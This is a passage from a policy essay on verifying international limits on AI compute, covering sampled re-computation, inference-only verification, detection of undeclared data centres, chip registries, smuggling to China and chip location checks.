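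This seems to improve on the Oxford scheme, since mutually trusted chips do not exist and could take years to make. But the system is more complicated, and an error in any cross-check could let a false record through.

### Re-running a sample of the work

Most of these designs rely on re-running parts of the declared work. The owner divides the work into segments and commits to a record of each. Inspectors pick some segments at random, repeat the computation on a computer they trust, and compare the results with the record. For inference, a segment might be a batch of customers' questions and the model's answers. For training, it might be the computation between two saved copies of the weights. The inspectors start from the first copy, train on the declared data, and check whether they get the second.

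Inspectors can learn a lot from a small sample. Suppose 1 per cent of the segments are false, meaning that the chips were doing something other than the declared work. The chance that a randomly chosen segment is genuine is 0.99, and the chance that 300 of them are all genuine is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

Inspectors who re-run 300 segments therefore have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one false segment. The total number of segments hardly matters, provided it is much larger than 300.

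Catching a 1 per cent deception is enough at some sites but not at others. The next table shows what share of a month's work a hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take up, and how many segments inspectors would need to re-run for a 95 per cent chance of catching it. The figures are for sites where every chip is busy and all segments are the same size.

| Size of site | Hidden run as a share of the month's work | Segments to re-run that month |
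|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 9.6% | 30 |
| 100,000 H100s | 0.96% | 310 |
| 1.5 million H100-equivalents (Colossus 2) | 0.064% | 4,700 |

Spreading the run over a year would not help the violator much, because inspectors would have twelve months of samples, even though each month's share of the run would be smaller. The sampling need not take much compute either. If a segment were one minute's work by one chip, repeating 4,700 of them would take less than 80 chip-hours. Real segments would be larger, because a frontier model runs on many chips at once.

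The calculation assumes that the inspectors choose segments at random and that the owner cannot predict their choice. The owner also has to commit to its records before it learns which ones the inspectors will pick, or it could correct just those. The calculation also assumes that re-running a false segment always exposes it. If it did so only half the time, checking 300 segments would give a 78 per cent chance of detection, and inspectors would need to check about 600 to raise that to 95 per cent.

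The calculation also depends on the records covering everything the chips did. Re-running a recorded job can show that it is genuine but cannot reveal jobs the owner never recorded, so the designs combine re-running with taps or power sensors.

Finally, it assumes that honest work always passes, which is hard to ensure. Computers round off numbers after each step, and chips may add the same numbers in a different order each time, so two honest runs of one model can differ slightly, occasionally by enough to change a word in the answer. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) therefore don't require an exact match, but measure how far the recorded words depart from what a trusted copy of the model predicts. Any tolerance for honest error also leaves some room for cheating. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, developers could probably use this tolerance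 to work around today's prototypes, but stricter measures, adopted early enough, could probably delay developers by at least a year.

A check that often misses a violation can become reliable when it is repeated. *Fides*, an open-source software testbed, includes a demonstration in which a simulated chip runs one covert training step during each round of inference. A single spot check catches it about 46 per cent of the time, but after ten rounds the chance of detection exceeds 99.7 per cent. The demonstration confirms the arithmetic, but the testbed has no connection to real hardware, so the result does not show that the method would work in a data centre.

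Cryptography may eventually replace some re-running. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the facts behind it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system that lets a company commit to one model and then prove that each answer came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. The proofs would not cover chips that produced no answers, so inspectors would still need the accounting.

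### What exists in December 2026

Assessments of whether verification is ready appear to conflict. *Verification of frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, lists the amount of computing and its division between training and inference among the things that parties could verify "today or in the near future". Harack and colleagues say that states cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute. Much of the difference arises because Harack and colleagues want a method that still works when a government is trying to defeat it, whereas it's already possible to measure what a cooperative company does with its chips. Baker and colleagues similarly expect that, without substantial further research, states could circumvent the chip features, taps and sensors.

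That research has reached the pilot stage. Amodo is building a system that combines network taps with the DiFR method on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed on racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods. The team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. Such tests matter because a device that works on an honest operator's computers may fail when an operator tries to cheat, and they provide the kind of evidence the field has most lacked.

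Much of the remaining work has barely started. Amodo has graded the 17 engineering projects that its approach needs, and according to *Fides* only four are active. Most of the others have not started or are not on track. One unsolved problem is how to wipe chips' memory reliably, so that an operator cannot continue a secret job afterwards. Jointly trusted data centres exist only as a design.

The field is also small. Perrigo's *TIME* article *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (2026) describes the people working on the technology as a small group of engineers. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended a workshop in May, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), but it covered the wider question of how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems.

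American and Chinese researchers have begun to discuss the problem together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Safe AI Forum, November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They report that the methods vary in maturity and call for research that both countries can trust. Joint research would help because each government will suspect a device that only the other has examined.

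Money does not seem to be the main obstacle. In a summary of a plan called *AI 2040* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Rodriguez and Cox put the cost of the initial verification hardware at single-digit billions of dollars. By comparison, matching the computing capacity of the Colossus 2 data centre alone with H100 chips would cost about $47 billion at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, although newer chips offer more capacity for the money.

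Time is scarcer. Scher and Thiergart expect the great majority of the methods they review to need years of research. The five years in the Oxford estimate start only when states make a serious effort, and a few pilots hardly count as one. An agreement signed in 2027 would therefore come into force before most of the equipment was ready.

It is also uncertain how far better equipment would influence governments. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, an appeal for more people to join the field, concedes that governments currently favour faster AI development and that the possibility of verification alone is unlikely to change their minds. It argues for starting now because leaders might later become convinced of the danger and have little time to act.

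### Whether to verify training as well

Engineers with limited time have to choose which claim to make provable first. *AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), has influenced this choice more than most plans. It recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence, which would otherwise arrive in 2030, until 2040. Under its verification plan, declared chips could at first run approved models (inference) but not train new ones. Verified training would come later.

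Inference is easier to check than training because inspectors have a fixed list of approved models and can test each answer separately. A training run may use the developer's secret data and methods, and each step depends on all the earlier ones.

Inspectors could also restrict inference sites physically. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips, for example in sets of 128, with fast links inside each group and only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could still carry answers to customers, because text takes up little data. It would make training a large model across groups impractical, because the groups would have to exchange corrections to the model's weights. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, one full set of corrections is two terabytes. Inspectors could enforce this restriction without seeing any code.

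A group could still train on its own. At the rate assumed above, 128 H100s would need about seven and a half months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But they would need only 23 days to reach 10²³ FLOP, MIRI's lower limit for further training of existing models, so the slow links would do much less to enforce that limit.

Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, cautions against putting most of the field's technical and political effort into this approach. She accepts that inference-only verification could support a coordinated pause on training, and that checking training is arguably harder. But verifying training would allow some of it to continue, for example below an agreed number of FLOP. She is not calling for work on inference-only verification to stop.

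Her caution matters because none of the numerical caps in the draft agreements, not even MIRI's, forbids all training. Inference-only verification cannot check such a cap because it cannot distinguish a small legal training run from a large illegal one. It suits an agreement that stops all training at the monitored sites, including training of medical or scientific models. Governments that would accept a cap might refuse a complete stop, in which case the finished technology would suit an agreement they would not sign.

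Approved inference at a declared site could still contribute to a prohibited model elsewhere through distillation. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor what leaves the site as well as what the chips do.

Starting with inference still seems sensible, because claims about inference are the ones engineers are closest to being able to prove. Putting off research on training until negotiators need it would be a mistake. In the meantime, states could allow a few training runs at sites where inspectors have unusually full access. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical inspection can often substitute for missing technology, if governments permit it.

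### Switching the chips off

If an agreement had to start now, the parties could shut data centres down and check that they stay off. *Notes on software based compute usage verification* points out that inspectors can check this by looking at how much power and cooling a large site uses. They would not need to see any code or weights, so the method largely avoids the tradeoff between transparency and security.

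A complete shutdown is much easier to verify than a partial one. Colossus 2 has about 830 watts of power for each H100-equivalent, so a thousand H100-equivalents, enough to break MIRI's ban in a month, would draw about 0.8 megawatts. Inspectors should notice an unexplained 0.8 megawatts if everything else at the site is off, but it is less than 0.1 per cent of the load when the site is otherwise running normally.

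Inspectors would also have to make sure that nobody moves the chips to another building. Scher and Thiergart say states could immediately start counting the chips and installing security cameras, as long as inspectors have access.

A shutdown stops harmless services along with dangerous training, and every party that complies loses those services. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), a survey by the blogger David (in Somerville), who disclaims expertise, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably require shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification would let the data centres turn back on. Until then, a government considering a pause has to weigh the danger of further training against the loss of most of the AI services its economy already uses.

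## Finding undeclared data centres

Monitoring every declared facility, or even switching them all off, achieves little if a party runs another data centre in secret. An undeclared facility is a data centre above the agreed threshold that its state has not reported. Inspectors can keep questioning the owner of a declared site until the records are consistent, but when they look for an undeclared site they have no location to start from, and no single visit can settle whether one exists.

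A search that finds nothing is still evidence, though how much depends on how good the search was. Suppose a government sees a 20 per cent chance that its rival has a hidden site, and runs a search that would find such a site 80 per cent of the time. If the search comes up empty, the chance that a site exists falls to

(0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 0.05.

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a country has an undeclared data centre, and a search would find it only 30 per cent of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the site exists falls only to about 15 per cent. No realistic search can reduce it to zero, so governments have to decide how much uncertainty to accept.

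American and Soviet negotiators faced that decision in early 1963, while discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative*, an article for the defence website War on the Rocks, that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year while the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, rather than results from seismology. Every extra visit that reassured one side also gave it a chance to spy on the other. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind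 that required intrusive inspection.

### Why detection fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to be used to break an agreement must be under a control regime. They divide the work into three sub-problems. "Preventing escape" means ensuring that controlled facilities are not used to break the rules. "Preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition" means ensuring that newly made chips go only to controlled facilities. "Detecting hidden capacity" means finding existing undeclared chips.

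For each policy, the paper looks for an enforcement breaking point, the compute threshold at which the policy stops working. The breaking point matters because thresholds have to keep falling as training methods improve.

Undeclared data centres become harder to find as the threshold falls, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings and inspectors have more buildings to search. By contrast, there is no obvious threshold below which controls on known facilities would fail. Inspectors monitor each chip individually, so a lower threshold means more sites and higher costs, but the method still works, and they can cut the power as a last resort. Controls on new chips also work well at lower thresholds, because only a handful of factories can make the chips.

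Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that successful verification depends on detecting hidden sites, because a regime that cannot find them monitors only the computing that states choose to show. They classify two of the eight proposals they compared, by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Aguirre, as having no measure for detecting hidden capacity. They do not conclude that research should concentrate on detection, because progress may be easier on the other sub-problems. If the parties fully controlled the supply of new chips, they would need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement began, because those sites could not grow or multiply afterwards.

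### What public sources reveal

Researchers without government powers can already find the largest sites. 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters* describes how Epoch AI does this by combining land-use maps, permits for gas turbines, and satellite or aerial images of cooling equipment. For example, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google data centre in Nebraska has 237 megawatts of power for its computing hardware and the computing capacity of 199,000 H100s.

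Analysts can also use satellite images to check company announcements. In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, compared the two at a Khazna data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis. FAS found that announcements did not always match the activity on the ground, and warned against relying only on official timelines, permits and company publications.

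Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located the facilities housing about 3 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 15 per cent. This understates what a search could find, because Epoch AI looked only for large facilities. It also identified the companies that own 15.7 million of the chips. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers.

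Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. The limit is very high, since a million chips would have two-thirds of the capacity of Colossus 2 if each matched an H100. It also depends on chips with a known owner not being in a hidden site. Knowing who bought a chip does not show where it is now, and the assumption is doubtful when the suspected violator is a government with power over the owner.

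### How small a site can a satellite find?

The clearest sign of a data centre from above is its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which becomes heat. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, removing that much heat takes large water-cooled chillers or rows of cooling towers, which look out of place beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. Smaller sites use the same kinds of cooling equipment as many other buildings. The next table lists these signs and how long each site would take to reach two of the proposed caps, assuming the same speed per chip as before.

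| Size of site | Power | Visible cooling | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI's cap) | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP (Miotti's and Aguirre's cap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 100 MW | Very large plant | 7 hours | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hotel or hospital | 29 days | 79 years |
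| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 9.5 months | 790 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them. That would be enough to enforce the looser cap for now, because a site just too small to find would need eight years to exceed it. But if the parties lowered the cap threefold each year to keep pace with better methods, after three years the same site could exceed it in about 107 days. If they had to lower it tenfold each year, the site would by then need only three days. MIRI's cap starts at that lower level, so satellites alone could not enforce it even on the day it took effect.

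The evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is thin. It comes mainly from a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. The classifier found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which drew 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. A classifier that could find half of such small sites would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen, so these misses do not show that small sites are undetectable. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the true limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure rests on a single analysis, and that more effort or secret intelligence methods might find smaller sites.

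As chips become more efficient, more computing can also fit under a detection limit measured in megawatts. At the Omaha site, 10 megawatts now supports about 8,400 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI projects that the site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028. At that ratio, 10 megawatts would support about 23,000.

Electricity records can also help find data centres, which draw a high, steady load day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads, and the US government has identified 137 such mines, some as large as 500 megawatts. Reading the records also requires help from utilities, which a government hiding a data centre would be unlikely to allow.

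Deliberate concealment makes each of these methods less likely to find a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten say that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot then be ruled out, although they think a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide. They also say concealment has been under-investigated, so this range is a judgement.

### False alarms

A search also flags some buildings that break no rules. Even a low error rate produces many false alarms when there are many buildings to check and few or no violations among them.

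Take a test that wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent sites. Estimates that Koopmanschap and Barten cite put the number of data centres worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Among 1,000 candidates the test would produce about 10 false alarms, and among 30,000 about 300. Now suppose exactly one candidate is a hidden AI site and the test has a 90 per cent chance of flagging it. The chance that any given flagged site is the real one is

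0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 10) ≈ 8 per cent

among 1,000 candidates, and 0.3 per cent among 30,000. If it is only an even bet that a hidden site exists at all, both figures roughly halve.

The real numbers may be worse, because the candidates include every building that resembles a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a cooling tower on a small building stands out, since only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have one. But an analyst who checked 100,000 such buildings would find about 3,000 with towers. Few of those would have enough cooling for 10 megawatts, so the list could be shortened considerably. It is unclear by how much, because the published account of Clymer's test gives its hits and misses but not how often it wrongly flagged a building.

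An alarm of this kind can justify further investigation but not sanctions, because a coalition that imposed sanctions whenever the test flagged one of 1,000 candidates would be wrong about eleven times in twelve.

Analysts can cut false alarms by requiring two different signs. If a second test also wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent sites, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, the 300 false alarms fall to three. But both tests must then flag a real site. If each catches it 90 per cent of the time, both do so 81 per cent of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten regard satellite images and power records as independent, so that combining them narrows the list more than either alone. They are probably less independent than that, because a cryptocurrency mine has both heavy cooling and a steady load, so both tests could wrongly flag it.

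### Inspections, insiders and intelligence agencies

The surest way to resolve a suspicion about a site is to inspect it in person. In a challenge inspection, one party demands access to a place that another has not declared, usually at short notice. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include such inspections. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, satellite images will probably be most useful in combination with them. The paper also suggests checking the designs of declared data centres, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear facilities, so that nobody builds one with hidden rooms for undeclared chips.

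The number of visits a state will tolerate still matters as much as it did in 1963. If the hidden site is among those flagged and inspectors choose at random, Washington's seven visits a year would give a 64 per cent chance of reaching it when there are 10 false alarms, and Khrushchev's three would give 27 per cent. With 300 false alarms, the chances would fall to about 2 per cent and 1 per cent. Better screening can therefore improve the chance of finding a hidden site more than a modest increase in inspections would, and it is less intrusive for the state being inspected.

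Daley warns that better technology can also make agreement harder. AI tools that help inspectors spot a violation also help them infer military or commercial secrets from the same data, so the inspected state has more reason to restrict access. Restricting access leaves more doubt, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more assurance. He imagines a jointly governed secretariat that would compare records of chip use with chip inventories. It would request access only when the evidence pointed to a breach, and this would be managed access, in which the host can shield unrelated secrets.

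People who work on a secret project can reveal sites that satellites would miss. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, because they have strong precedents and can test many kinds of claim. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that personnel-based methods could still work against a project scattered over many small sites, because it would probably need many accomplices.

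Suppose, for illustration, that a secret project has 200 staff, each with a one in 1,000 chance each month of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that someone does so within a year is

1 − 0.999²⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 91 per cent.

The chance that someone talks is 21 per cent with 20 staff, and the same with 200 staff who are each ten times less likely to talk. Whistleblowers are therefore a serious threat to a large project but a weaker one to a small or loyal team. Their reports may also come too late to interrupt a three-day training run, but planning and building the site takes far longer, and anyone involved could report it during that time.

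*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) classes remote sensing and whistleblowers as "national technical means", which a state can use alone, and separates them from methods that require access or agreements about hardware. Intelligence agencies' current ability to find AI computing is secret. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that they develop and deploy unilateral means of monitoring it, which suggests that IFP sees room for improvement.

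Intelligence can also be wrong, as it was about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion, and an agency may be unable to show its evidence without exposing a source. Challenge inspections would ease both problems. An agency could pass on a location without revealing how it found it, and inspectors from several countries could check the site themselves. If the tip was wrong, the inspectors would have made an unnecessary visit.

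### How long could a secret project last?

The most detailed recent modelling comes from the AI Futures Project, in whose *AI 2040* scenario the United States and China reach a deal in 2029. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary on Astral Codex Ten by the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, reports an estimate that the two countries could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Most of these are in data centres too large to hide, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to the others. If a cheating government hid the remaining 1.5 per cent and used them to train the most dangerous military AI it could, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, according to the summary.

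That figure is how long a hidden project would need, not how long it could stay hidden. In a reply to critics, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* says that such a project would have a hard time staying undetected. It would also have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal, even if the government had prepared competently to divert chips.

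Even a small share of the world's chips provides a great deal of computing power. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million chips, and 1.5 per cent of them is about 300,000. If each matched an H100, they would pass MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two hours and 10²⁷ FLOP in about three months. The *AI 2040* plan can tolerate a hidden project of this size because its monitored projects keep advancing, so the hidden one starts behind and has far less computing power. An agreement that halted frontier development could tolerate much less hidden computing power, because a hidden project would then have a fixed level of capability to overtake.

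The estimate also depends on accurate initial declarations. Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99 per cent of AI-relevant computing is in large data centres that states could declare, but a state could leave some of them out. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Dave Friedman objects that the parties would still have to trust each other's baseline declarations, the inspectors and the monitoring hardware. Customer records would expose only some omissions, because smugglers have already moved restricted chips into China (Kondi, *Covert Compute*, 2026).

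MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that using several detection methods together makes it "highly unlikely" that anyone could hide a training run spread over many sites. This is hard to reconcile with Koopmanschap and Barten's view that even a single site of 10,000 H100-equivalents might escape notice. Combining methods should help, but their more cautious view is the safer basis for a treaty, because nobody has publicly tested a full search against a government determined to defeat it.

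For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Chips come from a narrow supply chain, and tracking them works whether a violator gathers them in one building or spreads them over many. Inspectors would record where the chips are when the agreement begins and then make sure they stay monitored. Any search for hidden sites would then mostly be for chips that left the factory before tracking began, and the number of those chips grows every month that tracking is delayed.

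## Controlling the supply of AI chips

Tracking chips means controlling where new ones go, which states already have some practice doing. Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and several other countries. No other AI restriction comes as close to cross-border enforcement. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so they apply to manufacturers in Taiwan and buyers in Southeast Asia.

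China never agreed to these export controls and has no duty to help enforce them, so they show how well chip controls work when the destination country wants the chips to get through. A treaty would face the same problem with a state that had not joined or a member that was cheating.

### From factory to registered site

An AI chip starts as a design from a company such as Nvidia, which has no chip factory of its own. TSMC prints the circuits on silicon wafers, using ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and cuts the wafers into separate processors. Each processor needs high-bandwidth memory beside it, or it would spend most of its time waiting for data. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory in quantity. Koopmanschap and Barten report that TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor, and has no rival of comparable scale or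 quality. Other companies build the finished chips into servers and sell them to data centres.

Koopmanschap and Barten describe a control regime with three elements. Inspectors track every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored facility. Governments presume that any transfer of chips or chipmaking machines outside the regime is forbidden. Any factory whose output inspectors cannot track must stop production.

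Such a regime would rely on a chip registry, which lists each chip's identity, owner and location. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include one. It would work much like the accounts that nuclear inspectors keep for uranium and plutonium. Suppose a site has 10,000 registered chips, receives 2,000 more and hands in 150 broken ones. If inspectors then count 11,600 chips instead of the expected 11,850, the owner has to explain what happened to the other 250. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) judges it feasible to adapt nuclear accounting to chips in this way, and estimates that inspections would cost less than, or very roughly the same as, the nuclear non-proliferation inspections that states already accept. That estimate assumes rules that cover only very large-scale AI development in data centres.

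Koopmanschap and Barten think their regime would be technically sufficient today, because in the worst case governments could halt production at a handful of factories. Nobody can currently build a secret factory that makes frontier AI chips. But stealing enough chips in transit gets easier as compute thresholds fall, because a violator needs fewer of them.

This judgement leaves out commerce, law and national interests, the areas where export controls have had the most trouble. Only two of the eight proposals include a measure to detect illegal trade in chips.

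### The smuggling record

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 per cent confidence that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total AI computing power. The low end of the range is the best supported, because indictments and investigative journalism alone account for nearly 300,000.

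Other evidence also suggests large-scale smuggling. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers' advertised stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS considers the data patchy and probably unreliable. Customs records are stronger evidence. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

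The highest figure is from *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), which says that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power of more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. At about one kilowatt per H100, that is roughly 1.5 million chips. This figure is near the top of Epoch AI's range but may include chips that arrived in 2026.

Leaks on this scale may be tolerable if the aim is to slow a rival, but they would defeat a strict treaty. A thousand H100s are enough to break MIRI's ban within a month, and the median estimate of the leak is 660 times that number. To rule out a cluster of a thousand, a registry would have to account for 99.995 per cent of the world's 20.2 million AI chips. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would be easier to enforce. Reaching it within ten months takes about 100,000 H100s, so a registry would need to account for only 99.5 per cent of chips.

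The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of American controls, is small for this task, with several hundred staff. In 2023 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, put its budget at $200 million, which she compared to the price of a few fighter jets. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI chips to China, NBC News reported. The chips in that one case would be worth about six times the BIS budget even if that budget had doubled since 2023.

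*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from the manufacturer TSMC. If so, controls failed at the narrowest point in the supply chain because TSMC did not know who its customer was. Tracking chips from the factory onwards would not fix this unless somebody also checked the buyers.

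Manufacturers have monitored their own sales poorly. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once said in Taiwan that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes and disputes this remark. On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed smuggling was happening. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he still maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls.

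Senators questioning Nvidia's Jensen Huang asked mostly about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. But *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (AP, 2026) notes that Megaspeed had blocked some efforts to inspect shipments, and that the Justice Department is also investigating. A seller has little reason to press a customer of that size and no legal power to enter its buildings, a power that inspectors under a treaty would need.

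Some of the weakness came from the policy of the government that had imposed the controls. In December 2025 President Trump decided to allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip from the previous generation. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the resulting BIS rule could permit exports of up to one million chips, which is more than the median estimate of all the chips smuggled by the end of 2025.

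### Checking where a chip is

A registry records where a chip should be, and location verification checks whether it is still there. Inspectors can visit, the company can sign a statement, or the chip can respond to a signal, called a ping.

In a typical ping check, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key held in its hardware and returns it. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, and the message has to go both ways, so

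greatest possible distance = 100 km × reply time in milliseconds.

If a chip replies to a server within 5 milliseconds, it is within 500 kilometres of that server. Mainland China is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore at its nearest point, so a chip there would take at least about 20 milliseconds to answer a Singapore server over fibre. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make it seem nearer as long as the secret key stays inside the chip.

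The method is therefore better at confirming that a chip has not gone to China than at detecting one that has. A fast reply rules China out, but a slow reply might mean either that the chip is there or that the network is busy. If no reply comes, the chip may be in a smuggler's warehouse or just switched off. Regulators would still have to send somebody to inspect chips that reply slowly or not at all.

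Location checks also do not show who is using a chip or whether it is training a forbidden model. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, and those chips will pass every location check. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

Congress has not yet made location checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require them for advanced chips that leave the United States. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill, which usually becomes law. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the text includes new requirements for businesses to track their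 chips, and that the House might vote within days.

The Chip Security Act's effect would depend largely on how the Commerce Department applied it. The March version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism". If the final law keeps that deadline, the requirement might not begin until late 2027. The mechanism could be as little as periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, objects that periodic audits could be announced in advance, giving the owner time to move the evidence. The objection is sound, and nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits for the same reason.

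The chip industry's trade association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, that it could track its chips. Foster says the company never put this in writing.

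The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that location features could also give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. Supporters answer that the bill does not require the most dangerous features. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause saying that nothing in the bill requires a kill switch or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside an approved area. Without such a requirement, the bill is easier for foreign buyers to accept, but a regulator who finds a chip in the wrong country may be unable to turn it off.

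For an international agreement, the bill's largest gap is that it covers only exports. It would let the US government learn where foreign buyers keep American chips, without giving China any information about data centres in Tennessee or Texas. A treaty that bound both countries would need a registry covering both.

### How much time controls can buy

Controls get harder to maintain even if nobody relaxes them. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models each actor as comparing an AI capability's value to it with the cost of acquiring it. Once a leading developer has demonstrated the capability, that cost tends to fall as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. The number of actors who find the capability worth acquiring then increasingly exceeds the number the control regime is willing to tolerate, and the regime has to police the excess.

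Sytsma finds that a regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. Judging from the model's steps, the conditions seem to be roughly that falling costs keep drawing in new actors, that their demand outgrows the access the regime tolerates, and that holding them back becomes a greater burden than the regime can sustain.

Export controls work on the first step by raising the cost of acquisition. A simple calculation shows why the gain is temporary. If a control multiplies the cost by *m*, and the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, the control delays an actor by

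log *m* ÷ log *r* years.

| Yearly fall in cost | Delay if controls triple the cost | Delay if controls raise it tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 19 months | 3.3 years |
| Threefold | 12 months | 2.1 years |
| Tenfold | 6 months | 1 year |

These figures are illustrative and do not come from the RAND model. They assume that cost falls each year by the same proportion as the computation needed.

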